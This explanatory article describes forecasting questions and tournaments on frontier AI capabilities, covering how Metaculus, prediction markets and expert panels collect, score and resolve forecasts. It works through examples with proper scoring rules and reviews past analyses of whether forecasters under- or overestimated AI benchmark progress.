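# Forecasting tournaments and platform questions on frontier AI capabilities, and how they resolved

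## What these forecasting questions are and who asks them

A forecasting question is about a future event or quantity, and has a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. "Will AI overtake mathematicians?" is not one, because two people could still disagree about the answer ten years from now, even if they agreed on what had happened. "Will any AI system score 90% or more on FrontierMath before January 1, 2027?" comes much closer. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that researchers use to test AI systems. Forecasters answer with a number, usually a probability, which can be compared with the outcome after the deadline.

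Since 2019 a handful of organisations have collected many numerical forecasts about AI. Much of the public argument is about when machines will match people at most kinds of work, and nobody can score forecasts of that for years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), an overview from the research organisation RAND drafted mostly by language models under human direction, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses. A record has begun to build up on questions with near deadlines, many of them about test scores.

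### From draft to score

Metaculus, a forecasting website started by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, has documented its procedures in detail, so we can use it to follow a question from draft to resolution. The FrontierMath question above is invented, but we can imagine that a user drafted it in January 2025.

Any logged-in user of Metaculus can propose a question, though staff write many of them. Most of the work goes into the resolution criteria, the written rules that fix which outcome counts as which answer and which source decides. Someone writing a question about FrontierMath, for example, has to decide whether the developer's own test counts or only one by Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains FrontierMath. They also have to decide whether the system may try each problem several times, and what happens if Epoch later corrects faulty problems.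 Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell authors to define their terms, think through edge cases and name a fallback in case the chosen source stops publishing. They also recommend a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock: could a clairvoyant, given the question, tell definitively whether the criteria had been met? One of their examples of a question that fails this test is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply.

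Volunteer moderators elected by users then review the draft, typically within a week or two. Their checklist from Metaculus includes about a hundred words of background and absolute dates in place of phrases like "in this century". Metaculus also rejects questions that would take its staff more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, unless the subject is important enough. This rule favours questions about benchmark scores, which anyone can look up, over questions that are harder to resolve but may be more interesting.

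Forecasting begins on a question's open date. After that, Metaculus strongly discourages changes to the text, since a change could alter what earlier forecasters thought they were predicting. Metaculus hides the combined forecast at first so that the first few forecasts don't anchor the rest. Users set a probability with a slider and can change it at any time until the question closes. Metaculus combines the standing forecasts into the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. A forecast entered in January and never updated still counts in the autumn, but it has less weight.

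The close date is the last moment for changing a forecast. The resolution date, when the answer should be known, is often a guess. If a system passed 90% in March 2026, nine months early, Metaculus could move the effective close back to a time before the result was known, and forecasts would earn points only up to then. This keeps people from earning points by forecasting a result they already know.

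Only the site's administrators can then resolve the question, which means giving its official answer. They follow the written criteria wherever they can, and those criteria override the background text. For the questions it expects to matter most, roughly the top 1%, Metaculus may name a Resolution Council in advance, a person or group with authority to decide. A question may also end without an answer. Administrators resolve it as "Ambiguous" if they cannot establish what happened, perhaps because reports conflict, and they annul it if the facts are clear but the question did not account for them. Metaculus has separated the two only since April 2023, and forecasters get no score in either case.

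If a question has an answer, the site scores each forecast against the outcome, using a formula that gives forecasters the best expected score when they state their true beliefs. In an analysis of its own record on AI, Metaculus also weighted each forecast by how long it stood, so one that stood for two months counted twice as much as one that stood for one.

### Yes or no, how much, and when

Questions about the same subject can take three forms. A binary question, such as "Will any system reach 90% before 2027?", has a yes or no answer, and a forecast is a single probability. The answer can also be a quantity, as in "What will the highest score be at the end of 2026?", or a date, as in "When will a system first reach 90%?"

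A single number for a quantity or date would not show how sure the forecaster is, so Metaculus users draw a curve that spreads their probability over the possible values. If the question's author has left the upper end of the range open, users can put some probability beyond it. A date question can then resolve as "later than the last date offered", as many questions about distant AI milestones would if progress stalled. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked each panelist for only three values for the best FrontierMath score at a given date, which the true score had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The middle value is the forecaster's median, and the gap between the outer two shows the uncertainty.

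A yes/no question is easier to explain and resolve than one that asks for a number, but it discards information. Suppose the question is whether the best score will reach 90%, and it comes out at 89%. Everyone who leaned towards "yes" looks wrong, including a forecaster whose median was 91%, who would have scored well if asked to predict the number.

### Five ways of collecting forecasts

The forecasting exercises differ in who can take part, what they reward, and who decides how questions resolve. These differences affect how strong a forecast is as evidence.

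Anyone can forecast on an *open platform* such as Metaculus, and on most questions the only reward is a score and a public track record. Metaculus decides how its questions resolve.

A *prize tournament* also offers money. Metaculus runs many, often with an outside sponsor, and by default an algorithm divides the prize money according to the accuracy of each entrant's forecasts. Bots normally cannot win, but human entrants may consult AI tools. Metaculus again resolves every question at its sole discretion, and it generally leaves prizes unchanged if it later corrects a resolution. Under this model, a contested answer is likely to cost somebody money.

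In a *recruited panel*, the organiser picks the forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research organisation that works with Tetlock, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025, which asks five or six questions roughly every month. Murphy and colleagues report payments of $2,000 a year to an expert who completes every survey, $1,000 to a superforecaster and $8 a survey to members of the public. There are also prizes for accuracy and for the best written reasons. Superforecasters spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts. FRI resolves some questions from outside data and others from LEAP's own later surveys. For example, it asked forecasters to predict what share of the expert panel will agree, by the end of 2030, that a given weakness is a serious limitation of the best AI systems.

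A *one-off survey* reaches more people but holds them less accountable for their answers. Researchers typically write to people who have published at leading AI conferences and ask them the questions once. According to Murphy and colleagues, much of this work paid people for taking part, regardless of the quality of their answers, and the earliest surveys aimed to map opinion rather than pose questions that could later be resolved. Later surveys, notably those by Katja Grace and colleagues, included milestones that are easier to check. Still, a respondent who has little time and no stake in being accurate may simply express a hope or a fear. A single survey also can't show whether the same people later changed their minds.

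In a *prediction market*, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a share that pays $1 on "yes" costs 35 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 50% expects to gain 15 cents by buying it. Such purchases push the price up, so observers read the price as a probability. Traders who stake more move the price more, whereas Metaculus weights forecasters equally except for recency.

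Markets differ a great deal in who decides the answer:

- On Manifold the stakes are play money, which nobody can convert to cash, and the person who created the market resolves it by their own judgement. Moderators overturn the result only in exceptional circumstances.
- On Polymarket a winning share pays $1. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and others then have two hours to dispute it with a bond of their own. After a second dispute the holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the answer. An undisputed market takes about two hours to resolve, a disputed one four to six days.
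- Kalshi, an American exchange, also pays cash but keeps the decision to itself. As Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* explains, the company applies the rules in each contract to information from the source named there. Its rulebook of November 2024, which Kalshi filed with the US regulator, provides for an Outcome Review Committee.

So two markets with the same headline can pay out differently, even when nobody disputes the facts. Both Polymarket and Kalshi's *Market FAQs* urge traders to read the rules as well as the title. The advice also applies to anyone who quotes a market price as a forecast about AI.

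### Superforecasters and domain experts

Several of the exercises compare superforecasters with domain experts. Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a forecasting tournament, mostly on geopolitical questions. Forecasters in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year earned the title "superforecaster". A smaller number qualified later through high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site run by Good Judgment Inc., which maintains the list of superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, which suggests that their accuracy wasn't just luck.

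A superforecaster has shown skill at judging probabilities on subjects such as elections and wars, but need not know anything about machine learning. Organisers choose domain experts for their knowledge. For LEAP, FRI sought out highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers, and did not ask them for a forecasting record. Only resolved questions about a fast-changing technical field can show whether forecasting skill carries over to it.

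### The tests behind the questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Many questions are about the best published score, the highest that any system has reportedly reached by a given date. That score depends partly on the harness, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts, so the same model can score quite differently with different harnesses.

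Two of the recurring benchmarks test mathematics. MATH consists of problems from American high-school competitions. FrontierMath is far harder, and Murphy and colleagues compare its problems to ones that a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days on. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. QuALITY tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions on passages several thousand words long.

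Other benchmarks are closer to practical work. In SWE-bench Verified, the system must fix real bugs in open-source software, and the software's own tests determine whether the fix works. OSWorld is a set of everyday tasks on a computer desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. LiveCodeBench Pro draws its problems from programming contests and adds new ones over time, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle sets, originally grids of coloured squares, in which the system must work out an unstated rule from very few examples.

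METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would need. Unlike a percentage score, the time horizon has no ceiling at 100%, which makes it attractive for long-range questions. But it depends on METR's choice of tasks and on a fitted curve, so forecasters have to predict how METR will measure models as well as what the models will be able to do.

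### The exercises, 2019 to 2026

The table includes some organisers not yet mentioned. Hypermind is a company that runs prediction markets and contests, and the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned it to forecast benchmark scores. AI Impacts is the research group behind the surveys by Grace and colleagues. AI Digest publishes explanations of AI for a general audience and runs surveys that are one-off in form but have resolution criteria and a deadline a year away.

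| Forecasts collected | Exercise | Organiser | Participants | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Questions and tournaments on AI | Metaculus | Anyone; in an analysis by Metaculus, 2,052 users on 64 resolved yes/no questions and 1,114 users on 88 resolved questions about quantities or dates | Set for each question |
| 2021 | Contest on benchmark scores | Hypermind, for Jacob Steinhardt | Hypermind's forecasters | June 2022 to June 2025 |
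| 2022 | Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | FRI | Superforecasters and domain experts | 2024 to 2100 |
| 2022 and 2023 | Surveys of AI researchers | AI Impacts | Authors of papers at leading AI conferences | Mainly 10 to 50 years |
| Around the start of 2025 | One-year survey | AI Digest | Anyone | End of 2025 |
| From June 2025 | LEAP | FRI | In the first three surveys, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public (Murphy and colleagues) | End of 2025 to 2040 and later |
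| Around the start of 2026 | One-year survey | AI Digest | Anyone | End of 2026 (still open on 4 December 2026) |

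## How forecasts about AI are scored

Scoring a yes/no forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome rewards forecasters for exaggerating. Under this rule, a forecast of 80% earns 0.8 if the answer is "yes" and 0.2 if it is "no". Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the problem with a die. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, and a forecaster who says so earns 0.72 on average. One who says 5% earns 0.80 on average, and one who says 0% earns even more.

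A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. The Brier score, the log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) are all strictly proper. Using a proper rule matters even in a survey that doesn't pay for accuracy. Under the rule in the die example, a forecaster who knew the true chances would rank below one who overstated them, so the ranking would be wrong even if nobody had tried to game it. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* (2007) argues that only proper scores give internally consistent evaluations, whether or not anyone wants to influence the forecasters.

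### Yes/no questions: the Brier score and the log score

Let p be the forecaster's probability of "yes", and let the outcome o be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The Brier score is the squared error:

Brier score = (p − o)²

It runs from 0, for certainty in the right answer, to 1, for certainty in the wrong one. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is q but states p. The expected score is then

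q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

log score = ln p for a "yes", ln(1 − p) for a "no"

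The best possible score is 0 and all others are negative, so higher is better. Many statisticians, including Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, reverse the sign so that lower is better. Without that reversal, the expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). As p increases, the expected score rises until p reaches q and then falls, so forecasters again do best by reporting the probability they believe.

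Two groups in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gave chances of 2.3% and 8.6% to a result at the International Mathematical Olympiad that AI systems did then achieve. Their scores look like this:

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score | Brier score if it had not happened | Log score if it had not happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.955 | −3.77 | 0.0005 | −0.02 |
| 8.6% | 0.835 | −2.45 | 0.007 | −0.09 |

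Both groups' Brier scores were close to the worst possible. The Brier score depends on the distance between forecast and outcome, which was 97.7 percentage points for the group that forecast 2.3% and 91.4 for the group that forecast 8.6%. The gap between their log scores depends instead on the ratio of the two probabilities. 8.6% is 3.7 times 2.3%, and the natural logarithm of 3.7 is about 1.32, so the log scores differ by that amount. Because the two scoring rules use different scales, each group's result can be compared with a forecast of 50%, which would have had a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −0.69. The 2.3% group fell short of that baseline by 1.2 times as much as the other group on the Brier score, and by 1.75 times as much on the log score.

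Metaculus prefers log scores because they are more sensitive to probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and it particularly wants to forecast consequential events that are unlikely to happen. But one confident mistake can dominate a forecaster's whole record. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by less than 0.01 if the forecaster is right, but lowers it from −4.6 to −6.9 if they are wrong. A wrong forecast of 100% scores minus infinity, so Metaculus only accepts probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, so its average over a few dozen questions is steadier.

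The two rules can also rank the same forecasters differently. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this can happen even with unlimited data if neither forecaster has the true probabilities. Suppose that events like the Olympiad result happen 5% of the time. Over many such events, someone who always said 2.3% would have a better average Brier score than someone who always said 8.6%, because 2.3 is closer to 5, but the log score would narrowly favour the second. An organiser should therefore announce the rule in advance, and it is worth checking whether a claim that one group beat another holds under both.

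Definitions of the Brier score also vary. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the result (it also reverses the sign). A forecast of 50% then has a squared error of 0.5 instead of 0.25, so comparing scores from two publications without checking their definitions can lead to an error of a factor of two.

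### Quantities: the CRPS

For a question about a quantity, let F(x) be the probability that the forecaster gives to the quantity being x or less. If the outcome is y, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome is x or less, and 0 otherwise. Every possible value x implies a yes/no question: "Will the quantity be x or less?" The expression in the integral is the Brier score for that question, and the CRPS adds these up over all values of x. An honest answer minimises the expected Brier score at each x, so honesty also minimises the expected CRPS.

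Take a benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 where the best score turns out to be 0.8. Three forecasters each spread their probability evenly over a range:

| Forecast range | CRPS | Average distance from the outcome | Half the average distance between two draws | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.173 | 0.340 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.133 | 0.200 | 0.067 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.92 |

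For the range from 0.4 to 0.8, F rises steadily from 0 to 1 while the right answer to each implied question is still "no". The squared errors add up to 0.4/3, or 0.133, and there is no error above 0.8. For the range from 0.6 to 1.0, F is only 0.5 at the outcome, and the errors then shrink to zero, so the total is much smaller.

The middle columns calculate the same CRPS another way, as the average distance between the forecast and the outcome minus half the average distance between two values drawn at random from the forecast. The two narrow forecasts are equally wide, so their scores differ only because they are centred in different places. A single-number forecast has no spread, so the subtracted term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. The score can therefore compare people who gave one number with people who gave a probability distribution.

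The log score for a quantity is the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's curve at the outcome. Both narrow forecasts have a height of 2.5 at 0.8, so they get the same log score, although one was centred on 0.8 and the other ended there. If the benchmark score had been 0.81, the CRPS of the forecast that ended at 0.8 would have risen from 0.133 to 0.143. Its log score would have fallen to minus infinity, or to about −4.6 on Metaculus, which adds a small constant to every curve to prevent infinite scores. A different harness could easily move a benchmark score by one point, so the CRPS seems the safer choice for this kind of question.

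Metaculus saw a milder version of this on its own AI questions. At the time, it published a second combined forecast alongside the community prediction, which gave more weight to users with good records and pushed the result towards the extremes. According to Metaculus, the two forecasts did about equally well on the CRPS, but the second did worse on the log score because the crowd had already been overconfident on some questions.

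Some panels ask for an interval instead of a whole curve. For these, Gneiting and Raftery describe the interval score, which is also proper. For an 80% interval, the score is the width plus ten times how far the outcome falls outside the interval, and lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives 40% to 70% for a benchmark score and another gives 30% to 80%. If the outcome is 65%, the narrow interval scores 30 and the wide one scores 50. If the outcome is 75%, the narrow interval scores 30 + 10 × 5 = 80, and the wide one still scores 50.

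### What to compare a score with

A Brier score of 0.2 is hard to interpret without knowing what a forecaster with no knowledge would have scored. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, and choosing probabilities at random scores about 0.33 on average. For questions about quantities, the usual baseline spreads probability evenly over the permitted range, like the first forecast in the table.

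An even spread of probability and a "no change" forecast are both easy baselines to beat on AI questions. If the best published score on a benchmark is already 60%, an even spread from 0 to 100% puts most of its probability on values that are practically impossible. A "no change" baseline predicts that the best score at the deadline will be the same as today's. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, use one for wind speeds and call it "naïve yet surprisingly skilful". They take the latest reading and spread probability around it using the method's 19 most recent errors. But wind speeds can fall, whereas a best published score normally stays the same or rises, so beating "no change" on a benchmark may only show that the forecaster expected some progress.

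Extending the recent trend is a harder baseline to beat, but there are several ways to do it. Suppose the best score was 60% a year ago and is 80% now. A straight line gives 100% next year, while assuming the odds of a correct answer grow by the same factor as last year gives 91%. Anyone who chooses between these after seeing the result can make the forecasters look good or bad, so the baseline should be fixed when the question opens.

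A skill score is the share of the gap between a baseline score and a perfect score that a forecaster closed. Measured against the even spread, the forecast from 0.4 to 0.8 closed 23% of the gap in CRPS and the one from 0.6 to 1.0 closed 81%. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier version, the benefit of reporting something other than one's true belief becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Skill scores are therefore useful for reporting results but a poor basis for awarding prizes on a short list of questions.

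Metaculus builds the comparison into its Baseline score, which for yes/no questions is

Baseline score = 100 × (log₂ p + 1)

where p is now the probability given to what happened. Saying 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer would earn 100. The Olympiad forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% would have earned −444 and −254.

Metaculus's Peer score compares a forecaster with the other people who answered the question instead of with a fixed baseline. It is 100 times the difference between the forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else. If the two Olympiad forecasts had been the only ones, 8.6% would have scored +132 and 2.3% would have scored −132. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent Peer score on a question where a forecast of 50% would have done far better. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so they measure relative performance and depend on how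 strong the other forecasters were. Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by their total Peer score and pays in proportion to the square of that total, so twice the total earns four times the money.

### Forecasts that change over time

When a forecaster changes their mind, Metaculus averages their scores over time:

score = (1 / length of the period) × ∫ S(forecast standing at time t, outcome) dt

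where S is any of the rules above. In an example from Metaculus, a question is open for five days and resolves "yes". A user makes no forecast on the first day, says 40% on the second, 70% on the third, nothing new on the fourth and 80% on the fifth. The daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27.

The missing first day can count as 0 on this scale because 0 means no better than chance. A Brier score of 0, however, is a perfect result. In its study of AI questions, which used the Brier score and the CRPS, Metaculus instead began scoring at the first forecast.

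Milestone questions, such as "Will any system reach 90% before 2027?", can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the end. If Metaculus averaged scores only over the days until resolution, forecasters could score better by starting close to 100% and coming down later. An earlier edition of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of failing a performance review this week and losing their job at once. If Alex passes, there is a 5% chance that they will lose it at the end of the year. The honest forecasts that Alex will lose the job by the end of the year are 24% this week and 5% afterwards. These would earn +36 on average, while forecasting 99% this week and 5% afterwards would earn +68.

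Metaculus avoids this by assigning a score of zero to the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close. Honest forecasting then scores +56 and the trick scores +48. But people who correctly expect a fast result get little credit. Someone with a steady score of +80 on a year-long question that resolves after three months ends up with +20.

Platform users can keep updating their forecasts until the answer is almost obvious, so a fair comparison with a survey uses the platform's forecast from the date of the survey. Metaculus also calculates "spot" scores, which use only the forecast in place at one moment.

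### Unlike questions and different sets of questions

The CRPS is in the same units as the answer, so a question about the cost of a training run in dollars will dominate a simple average with a question about a benchmark score in percentage points. Metaculus avoids this by rescaling each question's range to run from 0 to 1, but scores then depend on the range that the question's author chose. Doubling the range would halve the CRPS of the same forecasts.

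Another solution is to standardise scores within each question. The organiser subtracts the average score of all forecasters on that question from each forecaster's score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores differ. A forecaster with a CRPS of 5 points on a benchmark question where the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2.5 did two standard deviations better than average. On a cost question, a CRPS of $30 million against an average of $40 million and a standard deviation of $20 million is half a standard deviation better. The two results can then be averaged. Like Peer scores, standardised scores only measure forecasters against each other. They can also magnify trivial differences on a question where everyone made almost the same forecast.

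ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of language models as forecasters, uses questions from forecasting platforms and questions drawn from datasets. According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, it scores the two types separately and gives them equal weight. Since March 2026 its main measure has been the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score. Always guessing 50% earns 50% on this index and perfect foresight earns 100%, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. A model's score on the index is not the percentage of questions it got right.

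Scores from different sets of questions can't be safely compared, even after rescaling. Suppose two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but one answers questions where the true chance is 5% and the other answers questions where it is 40%. The first has an expected Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.048, and the second has one of 0.40 × 0.60, or 0.24. They are equally good, but the first looks five times better. A forecasting exercise can improve its average score by asking more questions with obvious answers, and users who choose their own questions can improve theirs by picking such questions. Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to the same set of situations. In practice, this means comparing two forecasters only on the questions they both answered, even if there are few.

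### Telling bias from inaccuracy

None of these scores shows whether a forecast was too high or too low. If a model scores 80% on a benchmark, someone who expected 70% gets the same CRPS as someone who expected 90% with the same spread. To test whether forecasters underestimate AI progress, we need a measure that keeps the direction of the error.

One way to check calibration is to record the percentile at which each outcome falls in the forecast distribution. In the earlier example, the outcome of 0.8 is at the 80th percentile of the forecast from 0 to 1, the 100th percentile of the one from 0.4 to 0.8, and the 50th of the one from 0.6 to 1.0. We can learn little from a single question, but over many questions a calibrated forecaster's outcomes should be spread evenly, with about a tenth in each tenth of the distribution. Gneiting and colleagues describe how to read a bar chart of these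 percentiles. If the bars slope up or down, the forecasts are biased. A U shape often means the forecasts are too narrow, because too many outcomes land at the edges, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide.

If forecasters gave only their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, as in LEAP, outcomes fall into four bins. With 20 questions, each bin should contain about five outcomes. Counts of 1, 2, 5 and 12 from lowest to highest would suggest that the forecasts were too low. Counts of 8, 2, 2 and 8 would suggest overconfidence without a lean in either direction. Faster progress means a higher score but an earlier date, so the analyst must reverse the percentiles for a question about when a system will first reach 90% before pooling it with questions about scores.

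For yes/no questions, an analyst can compare the average probability with the share of events that happened. If forecasters gave an average of 30% on 40 questions, about 12 should resolve "yes". If 20 do, and "yes" always meant faster progress, the forecasters underestimated the pace of progress.

The other test is coverage. An 80% interval runs from the forecaster's 10th percentile to their 90th and should contain the outcome about 80% of the time. If the outcomes outside the interval are all above it, the forecasts were probably too low, while similar numbers above and below suggest that the intervals were too narrow.

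Checking how often outcomes fall inside a forecaster's 80% intervals is a weak test when there are few questions. If outcomes are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 12% chance of covering six or fewer out of ten, but only about a 0.3% chance of covering 24 or fewer out of 40. AI questions are rarely independent, because one unexpectedly strong model can beat the forecasts on several benchmarks in the same month. Forty questions with the same deadline may therefore provide much less evidence than forty independent ones.

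Good coverage also doesn't prove that forecasts are informative. Gneiting and colleagues simulated a forecaster who ignored all current information and always gave the long-run distribution. That forecaster's 90% intervals contained the outcome 90.7% of the time. An ideal forecaster achieved 90.0% with intervals that were 29% narrower, and had a better CRPS (0.56 against 0.78).

Biases can also cancel out. In another of their simulations, a head forecaster passes each task to one of three students at random. One student's forecasts are too low, another's are too high and the third's are too wide, but the pooled percentiles look almost perfectly even. Forecasters who were too low on mathematics and too high on robotics could also pass this test, so it is worth running the test separately for each subject.

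### Why a median usually beats its members

Most exercises combine their participants' forecasts into a median. On a single yes/no question, the median can't beat more than about half of the participants, because everyone whose forecast falls between the median and the outcome scores better. Its advantage over individual forecasters shows only across several questions.

Suppose three forecasters answer three questions that all resolve "yes":

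| | Question A | Question B | Question C | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 90% | 60% | 10% | 0.327 |
| Forecaster 2 | 60% | 10% | 90% | 0.327 |
| Forecaster 3 | 10% | 90% | 60% | 0.327 |
| Median | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.160 |

A different one of the three forecasters beats the median on each question, but each also makes one large error, which squaring penalizes heavily. The median avoids all three large errors. Metaculus adds that its community prediction is updated more often than most individual forecasts, because someone is usually responding to the news.

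On any question, the forecasters' average Brier score equals the Brier score of their average forecast plus the variance of the forecasts. The average forecast is therefore guaranteed to score better than the forecasters do on average whenever they disagree. The median forecast has no such guarantee, but a few absurd answers hardly move it, which is useful on an open platform.

Neither method can remove an error that everyone shares. If three people give 10%, 20% and 30% for an event that then happens, their median is 20%, and adding a thousand more people who think the same way won't raise it. A crowd's median can therefore score better than nearly all of its members over a long list of AI questions and still be too low on most of the questions.

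## The contests of 2019 to 2023: Metaculus and Hypermind

The first review of a crowd's AI forecasts found weak evidence that the crowd expected too much progress. In July 2021 Charles Dillon, a forecaster volunteering for the research group Rethink Priorities, collected all 259 questions that Metaculus had filed under AI. He could use 64 that had resolved: 41 yes/no questions about whether something would happen by a given date, 16 about quantities and 7 about dates. He used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious.

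On the yes/no questions, the community's probabilities implied that about 17 of the 41 developments would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, which Dillon doubted, a calibrated crowd would see 11 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. All the questions ran for less than a year, and half ran for 77 days or less. A question could also resolve "no" for reasons that had little to do with the technology. On some questions, nobody appeared to have tried to improve the score. On another, a system met the technical requirements, but its developers had not met the question's requirement to submit the result to a journal.

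Of the 16 quantities, eight showed faster progress than the crowd predicted and eight showed slower progress. Only two fell between the crowd's 25th and 75th percentiles, compared with the eight or so expected from a calibrated crowd. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would get two or fewer in that range about 0.2% of the time, so the evidence for overconfidence is stronger than the evidence that the crowd tended to overestimate or underestimate progress.

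Six of the seven date questions that had resolved did so earlier than expected, but this doesn't necessarily mean the crowd was too pessimistic. Most of the 41 date questions were about events expected years away, and these could only have resolved by 2021 if the events came early. Dillon therefore checked how many questions the community had expected to resolve by then. It had given five of them at least a 75% chance, and only two had resolved.

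His sample was also missing some overdue questions. Someone who had written many of the unresolved AI questions told him that up to 40 overdue ones would be resolved within weeks, but eighteen months later this still hadn't happened.

### The Open Philanthropy tournament

In 2019 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus, in a tournament with prize money and 111 questions. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had resolved unambiguously. Javier Prieto's analysis, which Open Philanthropy published that year, tested whether the forecasts consistently overestimated or underestimated progress. He used the Metaculus Prediction, a combined forecast that gave more weight to users with good records, as it stood when each question closed. He calculated each outcome's percentile in the forecast distribution, reversing it on questions where a lower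 value meant faster progress, so that a higher percentile always meant faster progress.

Over all 69 questions the percentiles were spread evenly enough that a statistical test found no bias. The picture changed when Prieto separated the questions by subject:

| Subject | Typical question | Forecasts compared with outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best published score by a given date | Too low |
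| Computing power | Performance per dollar of the best graphics chip, or total power of the world's top 500 supercomputers | Too high |
| Publications | Number of preprints in a branch of machine learning by a given date | Too high |
| Economics | Stock-market value of certain technology companies | Slightly too high, but consistent with no bias |

The errors in different subjects had cancelled out. The differences between benchmarks and computing power, and between benchmarks and publications, were statistically significant. The difference between benchmarks and economics was clear on one of Prieto's tests and borderline on the other.

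One possible reading is that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its economic effects and the attention it gets lag behind. Prieto was wary of this reading because some of the other measures have little to do with AI progress. Most of the top 500 supercomputers run numerical simulations, and some have no graphics chips. The number of preprints over six months may depend on when conferences set their deadlines. So the overestimates on those measures offset the underestimates on benchmarks only in the statistics. The benchmark result comes from only part of a set of 69 questions, most of which came due before or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It is good evidence that forecasters in that tournament tended to underestimate benchmark progress, but it can't show that the tendency persisted.

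Prieto also looked at the biggest misses and found no case where a surprising paper published the day before the deadline had spoiled a good forecast. Forecasts that were too optimistic tended to be far too optimistic. The outcome fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, although with calibrated forecasts it would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

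The forecasts had an average log score of 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions about quantities on Metaculus. Spreading probability evenly scores 0 on this scale, and about 70% of the forecasts beat that. Prieto concluded that Metaculus had only narrowly beaten chance.

A Metaculus employee objected to both comparisons. A perfect forecaster doesn't always beat an even spread. The sum of two dice has eleven possible values, and someone who knows the exact odds gives 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 each a probability below one in eleven. One of these comes up a third of the time, so that person beats the even spread on only two rolls in three. The 70% is therefore weak evidence of skill. The employee also pointed out that many tournament questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is rare on Metaculus, where users could usually keep updating their forecasts until much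 closer to resolution.

Prieto's data partly address the second objection. Within the tournament, he found no relationship between the score and the time from close to resolution. But he was mostly comparing intervals of less than a year with intervals of about two years, and the objection concerns questions that stay open until shortly before they resolve. The difference between 0.701 and 2.17 could reflect harder questions, earlier closing dates or weaker forecasting, and these data aren't enough to separate these explanations.

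Scores also didn't improve with the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100. For comparison, Prieto scored an earlier series from late 2019 and early 2020 that included top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts. They averaged 1.766 on quantities, far better than in the tournament, and showed no bias. That average covers only 11 questions, which differed from the tournament's, so it doesn't show that the selected group was more skilled.

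### The argument over "near chance"

In March 2023, Vasco Grilo's *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* examined Metaculus's record on yes/no questions in its "artificial intelligence" category. The community prediction had a Brier score of 0.237, which Grilo called close to random, since always predicting 50% scores 0.25. Its score across all subjects was 0.126. The Metaculus Prediction did better in the artificial intelligence category, scoring 0.168.

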